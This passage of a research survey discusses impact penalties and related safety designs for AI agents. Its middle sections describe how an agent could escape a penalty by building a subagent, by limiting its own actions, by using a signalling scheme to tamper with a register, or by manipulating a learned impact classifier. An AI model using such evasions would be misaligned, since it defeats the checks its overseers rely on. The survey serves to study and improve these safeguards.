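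Naiff and Goel don't solve the tampering problem either. When they explain Armstrong and Levinstein's penalty, they assume that the agent leaves its model alone. They also propose studying how agents might get around a penalty when they see only part of the world and have imperfect models. They concede in a footnote that tampering with the model is an obvious way to do this, so researchers would have to assume some restrictions from the start.

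They also suggest that, once the agent has a model of the world, people could rate the impact of actions and train a separate classifier on the ratings. This training would leave the agent's model unchanged, so it wouldn't disturb the learned idea of impact. But they warn that the agent might learn to manipulate the classifier.

### Escaping the penalty by building another agent

An agent can also escape a penalty while its model stays accurate. AUP and relative reachability measure what the agent itself can do, so they may miss what a second agent can do. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (Armstrong, 2020) examines which penalties an agent could escape by building such a "subagent".

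In Armstrong's grid, a robot gets its reward when any robot reaches a blue button. The penalty uses one auxiliary goal, pressing a red button, which is 8 steps from where the robot starts. The short route to the blue button takes 9 steps, but it triggers the penalty because moving closer to the red button makes the robot more able to press it. A detour that avoids the penalty takes 28 steps.

The robot can instead build a subagent from nearby parts and send it along the short route. Even when the subagent is beside the red button, the robot is still eight steps away, so its own ability hasn't changed and the penalty is zero. This plan is better than the detour if building takes fewer than 19 steps. With a discount factor of 0.9 and five steps of building, it is worth 0.9¹⁴, or about 0.23, compared with 0.9²⁸, or about 0.05, for the detour.

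This works only if the first robot gives up some control. If the subagent obeyed orders, the first robot could tell it to press the red button, and the penalty would count that as the first robot's own ability.

Penalties for lost ability are harder to escape. In another of Armstrong's grids, the subagent has no legs, so the first robot would have to hand over its own legs. The first robot could then no longer reach the red button, and the penalty would apply unless the subagent still took orders.

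The stepwise baseline offers much less protection because it never penalizes an agent for doing nothing. The robot only needs to build the subagent without changing its own measured ability, and can then stand still while the subagent acts. Armstrong's subagent waits two steps after it is switched on. The robot could still walk to the red button unhindered during that time, so there is no penalty for switching on the subagent.

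Comparing outcomes several steps ahead can close this loophole if the comparison assumes that the agent keeps doing nothing. The subagent then can't behave well in the imagined future and differently in the real one, because the agent does the same thing in both. From then on, the penalty works much as it would under the inaction baseline.

| Penalty | Can a subagent defeat it under the stepwise baseline? | Under the inaction baseline? |
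|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and Levinstein's penalty on coarse variables | Yes | No |
| Relative reachability | Yes | No |
| AUP | Yes | Mostly |

Armstrong and Levinstein's penalty does better under the inaction baseline because it measures changes in the world, whoever causes them. Relative reachability does better because it penalizes only losses. However, Naiff and Goel argue that a subagent could still help an agent gain power, and that a powerful enough agent could do great damage without losing any of its options.

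The problem is hard to fix by adding the subagent's abilities to the agent's own, because designers would have to define a subagent in advance. Armstrong also points out that the robot could achieve the same result by rolling a boulder towards the blue button. A reader suggested removing the comparison with doing nothing, but noted that the agent would then have a reason to stop people from becoming good at the auxiliary goals.

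The agent may not need a subagent. It could restrict its own future actions, for example by making itself unable to turn while walking. It could then walk straight past the red button without becoming more able to press it.

The agent could also use a subagent to tamper with the register from the previous section. Suppose it builds a subagent that waits a step and then alters the register, unless the agent keeps signalling it not to. The agent could keep the register unaltered forever by signalling, so its ability to pursue the register goal is still worth 10. AUP's penalty is therefore zero under the stepwise baseline with a one-step comparison. The agent never signals, and the subagent alters the register. No penalty weight can deter this, whereas a weight above 9 or 90 was enough when the agent altered the register itself.

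Under the 2021 definitions, escaping the penalty is not itself tampering, because the penalty still works as written. Escaping it is closer to the boat race, where the scoring worked but measured the wrong thing.

### Removing the incentive instead of penalizing the effect

Another approach is to give the agent no reason to influence certain parts of the world. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) calls a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for it and an agent could easily do harm by influencing it deliberately. A person's political beliefs are one example. The reward function is another, since a rule against altering it may stop working once the agent has altered it.

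Their agent counts only the effects on reward that don't pass through the delicate part. To do this, it evaluates each action as if the delicate part would develop in a default way regardless of what the agent does. Designers can base the default on a trusted policy, a rule for how that part usually changes, or its present condition.

In one example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing in the path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. The path-specific agent treats the person's position as delicate, so it evaluates the short way as if the person were still there, and takes the long way.

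If the person is already in the river for some other reason, the path-specific agent takes the short way. Farquhar and colleagues also tested an agent that acted at random 10 percent of the time, so it sometimes pushed the person by accident. When they deducted 11 for each push, the ordinary agent scored −1 and the partly random agent averaged 0.9.

An impact penalty discourages changes to the world regardless of why the agent makes them. A path-specific objective only stops the agent from using the delicate part as a means to reward, so a robot might still knock over a vase in passing. A path-specific objective is therefore safe only if accidental effects are unlikely to be harmful, a condition Farquhar and colleagues call stability.

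Their second experiment simulated a case without stability. A system recommended articles, and its users grew more interested in whatever it showed them. Removing the system's incentive to change users' preferences slowed the drift but didn't stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift.

Farquhar and colleagues show that several remedies for reward tampering fit this framework. Judging the future by the current reward function, for example, amounts to holding a delicate part at its present value. Judging impact by the present model could fit too, with the agent's model as the delicate part. The path-specific objective would then remove the reason to falsify the model, and the impact penalty would protect the vase. This combination is an inference, and it would be hard to implement because experiments alone usually can't isolate effects along particular paths over more than one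 step. Designers would need a simulator or further assumptions.

### Other links, and a missing experiment

In their 2021 paper on tampering, Everitt and colleagues leave side effects to future work, but suggest that agents uncertain about their future reward function may be more careful. In the vase example, suppose the robot has no impact penalty but assigns probability p to later learning that breaking the vase reduces its reward by 5. The shortcut is then worth 3 − 5p, so the robot prefers the safe path if p is greater than 0.4.

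*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proposes a design for corrigible agents, which let people correct them or switch them off. It gives the agent five separate objectives, including a version of AUP based on the agent's beliefs, and ranks the task last. No amount of task reward can then outweigh the low-impact objective, so the robot would refuse the shortcut even for a reward of 3,000. But if the robot's model didn't include the vase, the two paths would look equally harmless, and the robot would choose between them by task reward.

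Nayebi proves that the probability of a safety violation stays bounded even when the agent learns these objectives with small errors. But if an adversary can modify the agent, no general procedure can determine whether it will ever stop being corrigible, although its corrigibility can be certified over a limited number of steps.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* reuses the form of AUP's penalty with language model agents, but replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from separate overseers.

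None of these works tests an impact penalty on an agent that can alter its reward or the penalty. A limited search of papers from 2023 to 2026 found no such test, though one may exist. Two experiments come close to such a test.

In the grid Metoyer used, the agents could alter their internal reward, but the penalty that solved the problem was a fixed amount for each button press and didn't measure impact.

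The other is the calculation by Opryshko and colleagues, who found no workable penalty for departing from a trusted policy in the rocks-and-diamonds task. The penalty resembles the one Laidlaw and colleagues proposed. In this task and three other gridworlds, Opryshko and colleagues measured each policy's observed reward J and its distance D from the trusted policy, then looked for a penalty weight λ at which J − λD was highest for the ideal policy.

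There may be no such weight, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the trusted policy earns 1, the ideal policy earns 3 at a distance of 2, and the exploiting policy earns 10 at a distance of 4. The ideal policy beats the trusted one only if 3 − 2λ > 1, so λ must be below 1. It beats the exploiting one only if 3 − 2λ > 10 − 4λ, so λ must also be above 3.5. If the exploiting policy earned only 4, any weight between 0.5 and 1 would work.

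In many cases across the four gridworlds, no weight worked. An impact penalty could face the same difficulty if a large false reward required only a small change to the world. But the calculation doesn't show how often that would happen, because it measured how unusual the agent's behaviour was, not its impact. Opryshko and colleagues also compared policies they had already trained, rather than training an agent with the penalty.
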